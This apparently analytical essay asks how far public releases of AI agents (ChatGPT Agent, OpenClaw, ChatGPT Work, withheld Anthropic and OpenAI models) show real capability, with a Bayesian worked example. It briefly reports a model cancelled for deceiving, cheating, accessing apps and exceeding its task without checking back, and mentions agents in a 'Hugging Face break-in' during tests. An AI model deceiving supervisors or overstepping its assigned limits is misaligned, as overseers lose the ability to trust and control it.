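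Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, many of whom agreed. Of the 20 who gave a clear opinion, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company and the government. Twelve of the 25 mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to keep models in-house, and ten mentioned limited computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case renting it to customers would be a waste. Another expected companies to keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on the larger models' outputs. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and seven of those 25 were found through a search for papers on self-improving AI and similar subjects, so people who take these scenarios seriously were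 probably overrepresented.

A company can both use a model internally and sell it later. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), in a version updated this year, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them. As long as companies follow this pattern, public agents provide a slightly outdated lower bound on what existing agents can do. If companies started keeping their best models to themselves permanently, outsiders could infer very little from the lack of a release.

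### ChatGPT Agent in 2025

ChatGPT Agent shows that a launch can be weak evidence that capable agents are emerging. The agent peaked at four million weekly users, which was about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users but only 0.6% of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT each week. According to The Information, OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent. Most of the agent's users left within months, and OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

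This only partly supports the premise that users abandon what fails. According to The Decoder, some subscribers didn't know the agent existed and others couldn't think what to use it for. Both groups would have ignored even an excellent agent. OpenAI responded by turning to agents with a narrower purpose, such as one that recommends products to shoppers.

The case also shows why "paying users" is ambiguous. These people paid for ChatGPT as a whole, and the agent came with it, so their subscriptions were no evidence that they valued the agent. They stopped using it even though they had already paid for it, which is quite good evidence that they didn't value it.

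### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its users' own devices and takes instructions through the messaging apps they already have. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and it spread without a large company behind it. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

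By 15 February 2026 the project had 196,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and by 26 August it had about 388,000. It gained an average of about 2,400 a day in its first 12 weeks and 1,000 a day after that. Between those dates, commits, or saved changes to the code, rose from 10,000 to more than 80,000, so the daily rate tripled from about 120 to about 365. Curiosity was fading while development sped up, which suggests that at least the developers found the project worth their time. But coding agents can write commits too, and neither stars nor commits measure how many people used the project or how many tasks it finished.

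AutoGPT also attracted enormous attention in 2023, though its models were too weak to stay on task. An agent can become popular without being capable, so OpenClaw's popularity is weak evidence of its ability.

Mass public deployment is better evidence of what people will let agents do than of what agents can do. OpenClaw's popularity suggests that many people were willing to give an agent access to their devices and messages. But OpenClaw is a scaffold, so its ability comes mostly from the model its user connects. Models could presumably have done much of the same work before Steinberger wrote the software. If so, the lack of such an assistant in October 2025 would have been poor evidence that models couldn't support one.

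### ChatGPT Work

The first three months of ChatGPT Work were very different from those of ChatGPT Agent. The number of people using ChatGPT Work or Codex each week more than tripled between late July and the end of September, to over 35 million. If people had only been curious, weekly use would probably have peaked and then fallen.

Even so, the count doesn't show how many people return. If 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users tried an agent each week and none ever came back, the weekly count would be 36 million, and OpenAI wouldn't run out of new people for 33 weeks. That case is extreme, and many users surely do return, but a count taken 12 weeks after launch can't rule out high turnover. High turnover would be less plausible if most of the users were subscribers. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that ChatGPT has just over 100 million paying users, and 35 million new people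 a week would exhaust them in three weeks. Publishing the share of agent users who subscribe would therefore also help show how many return.

The number of paying users seems to have grown quickly. In February OpenAI reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If the new figure counts the same two groups, the total rose by about 70% while ChatGPT's weekly audience rose by a third. Agents may be one reason, but a subscription also covers the rest of ChatGPT. Spending on ChatGPT Work would be more informative. The Next Web reports that the product's price depends on use, so a business that exceeds its allowance presumably pays for failed jobs as well as successful ones.

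OpenAI named Zapier, RingCentral, Virgin Atlantic and Nvidia as early customers, and said that finance teams used its agents to gather data, reconcile figures and build presentations at the end of each month. Sellers tend to name their happiest customers, but month-end reporting is still useful to watch because it recurs on a fixed date and other people rely on the result. If many finance teams still used the agents after a year, reviewed their work less and less, and had no more errors than before, that would be strong evidence for claim 2. For now, administrators can restrict the agents' tools and review their actions, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely they do so.

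### Withheld and delayed models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners (Willison, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Reddit users discussed whether this was marketing, and recalled that OpenAI had announced GPT-2 but initially withheld it on safety grounds (InfoQ, 2026).

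A public release is useful evidence partly because it lets outsiders test what the company has said. Sceptics had no way to do this in April, but two months later they did. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that the newly public Claude Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, so customers could also judge whether it was worth the price.

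Even then, the public version didn't reveal everything, because Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Someone testing Fable 5's hacking skills might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 without realising it.

The other case is harder to interpret. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Yet people had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed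 apps*.

An expectation is weaker evidence than a test result, but the cancellation is still almost no evidence against the model's ability. It is fairly strong evidence that the model was untrustworthy, and an agent that deceives its supervisor is unfit to work alone, however many tasks it can finish. The cancellation also shows that a company may have a highly autonomous agent that it can't responsibly sell.

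Both delays were short. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos within about two months, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both companies also announced what they were withholding, so outsiders at least knew a stronger model existed.

### An example with numbers

These cases suggest that the probability of a release is well below 100% when agents are capable and well above zero when they aren't. The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose an evaluator gives a 25% chance to the claim that one company's agents meet claim 2. They think the company would have a 70% chance of releasing agents to millions of people if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it's false. By Bayes' rule, a release raises the probability of the claim to

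$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.70}{0.25 \times 0.70 + 0.75 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.175}{0.475} \approx 37\%$$

If there is no release, the same calculation with 30% and 60% gives about 14%.

Now suppose many customers pay for the agents, leave them unattended and keep doing so for a long time. The evaluator gives this a 50% chance if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it's false. Observing it would raise the claim's probability from 25% to about 77%.

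The table shows how these results fit together in 2,000 imaginary situations, 500 of which have capable agents. It assumes customers can't use the agents without a release.

| What happens | Agents capable | Agents not capable | Probability that agents are capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 150 | 900 | 14% |
| Release, but no sustained, paid, unattended use | 100 | 525 | 16% |
| Release, then sustained, paid, unattended use | 250 | 75 | 77% |
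| All releases | 350 | 600 | 37% |

If a release never leads to sustained, unattended use, the probability that capable, autonomous, general-purpose agents are emerging is 16%, hardly higher than if the company had released nothing. Most of the evidence therefore comes after the launch. In the first week, when nobody can know whether people will keep using the agents, the right estimate is 37%.

The 77% already includes the evidence from the release. Someone who first raised the probability to 37% and then applied the full likelihood ratio of 10 for sustained use would count the release twice and get 85%.

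The results depend heavily on how likely weak agents are to be released and used. If hype raised their chance of release from 40% to 65%, a release would raise the probability only to 26%. If customers were careless enough that weak agents had a 15% chance of sustained, unattended use, observing such use would raise the probability to 53% instead of 77%. The results also depend on secrecy. If companies kept so many strong models internal that capable agents had only a 40% chance of release, the same as weak ones, a release would be no evidence either way.

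A whole industry releasing nothing is more informative than one company releasing nothing. If three rivals had similar agents, made independent decisions and all released nothing, the probability would fall to 4%. But their decisions wouldn't be independent, since a new law or a shortage of computing power would affect all three, so the right figure is between 4% and 14%.

ChatGPT Work is stronger evidence than a bare release but weaker evidence than sustained, unattended use. If growth like that of its first three months had a 45% chance of happening when capable agents are emerging and a 15% chance when they aren't, seeing it would raise the probability that they are emerging from 25% to 50%. Someone who thinks office workers would quickly adopt any moderately useful assistant should use a ratio between those two chances much closer to 1 than the 3 used here.

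### Evidence of ability and importance for society

Releasing an agent to the public can matter a great deal without revealing anything new about its ability. Suppose a company's staff have used an agent for three months and published good measurements of what it can do. When the company releases it, informed people learn nothing new about its ability, but millions of others can now benefit from it, misuse it or suffer from its mistakes. If 35 million people each gave it one job a week and 1% of those jobs led to a harmful mistake, there would be 350,000 harmful mistakes a week.

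A deployment can also provide useful evidence for claim 2 while having almost no effect on the economy. If a hundred accountants left an agent to work alone for a year and independent auditors checked its work, the results would be better evidence than ten million people trying it once.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so society can worry less about the speed of development. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) replies in effect that internal use is "upstream" of public release. When a company uses its best models to speed up research, it affects what the public will get and when, and outsiders cannot notice problems and complain. The Hugging Face break-in supports this concern, because the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own tests rather than working for the public. Public deployment is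 therefore a poor guide to when AI starts to matter, even if most of its effects come later.

### Questions to ask about a deployment announcement

1. **What is new?** A company may have a better model, or it may have moved the same one into a more popular app, lowered the price or opened it to free accounts. Only a better model or scaffold is a change in ability.
2. **Would the company have launched a mediocre agent anyway?** A rival's launch, a conference or an approaching stock market listing all make this more likely, and so make the launch weaker evidence.
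3. **Who is still using it after six months?** The best figure is the share of people from the launch month who still give the agent the same kind of work. A weekly total can grow while most users leave.
4. **Who pays for the next job?** A customer who pays extra for each job has more reason to stop when the agent fails than a subscriber who gets it as part of a package.
5. **How much do people check?** It is a good sign if customers check less as they gain experience, provided that audits find no increase in errors. The company itself may not know, since Anthropic, for one, couldn't follow whole sessions of its customers' agents.
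6. **In which kinds of work do people come back?** Lasting use in accounting, design and law would be evidence of generality. Heavy use by programmers wouldn't be, however many of them there are.
7. **What is the company keeping back?** It may have a stronger model in internal use, or the public version may pass some requests to a weaker one. If so, the release shows the least that the company's AI can do, and outsiders can only guess at the most.
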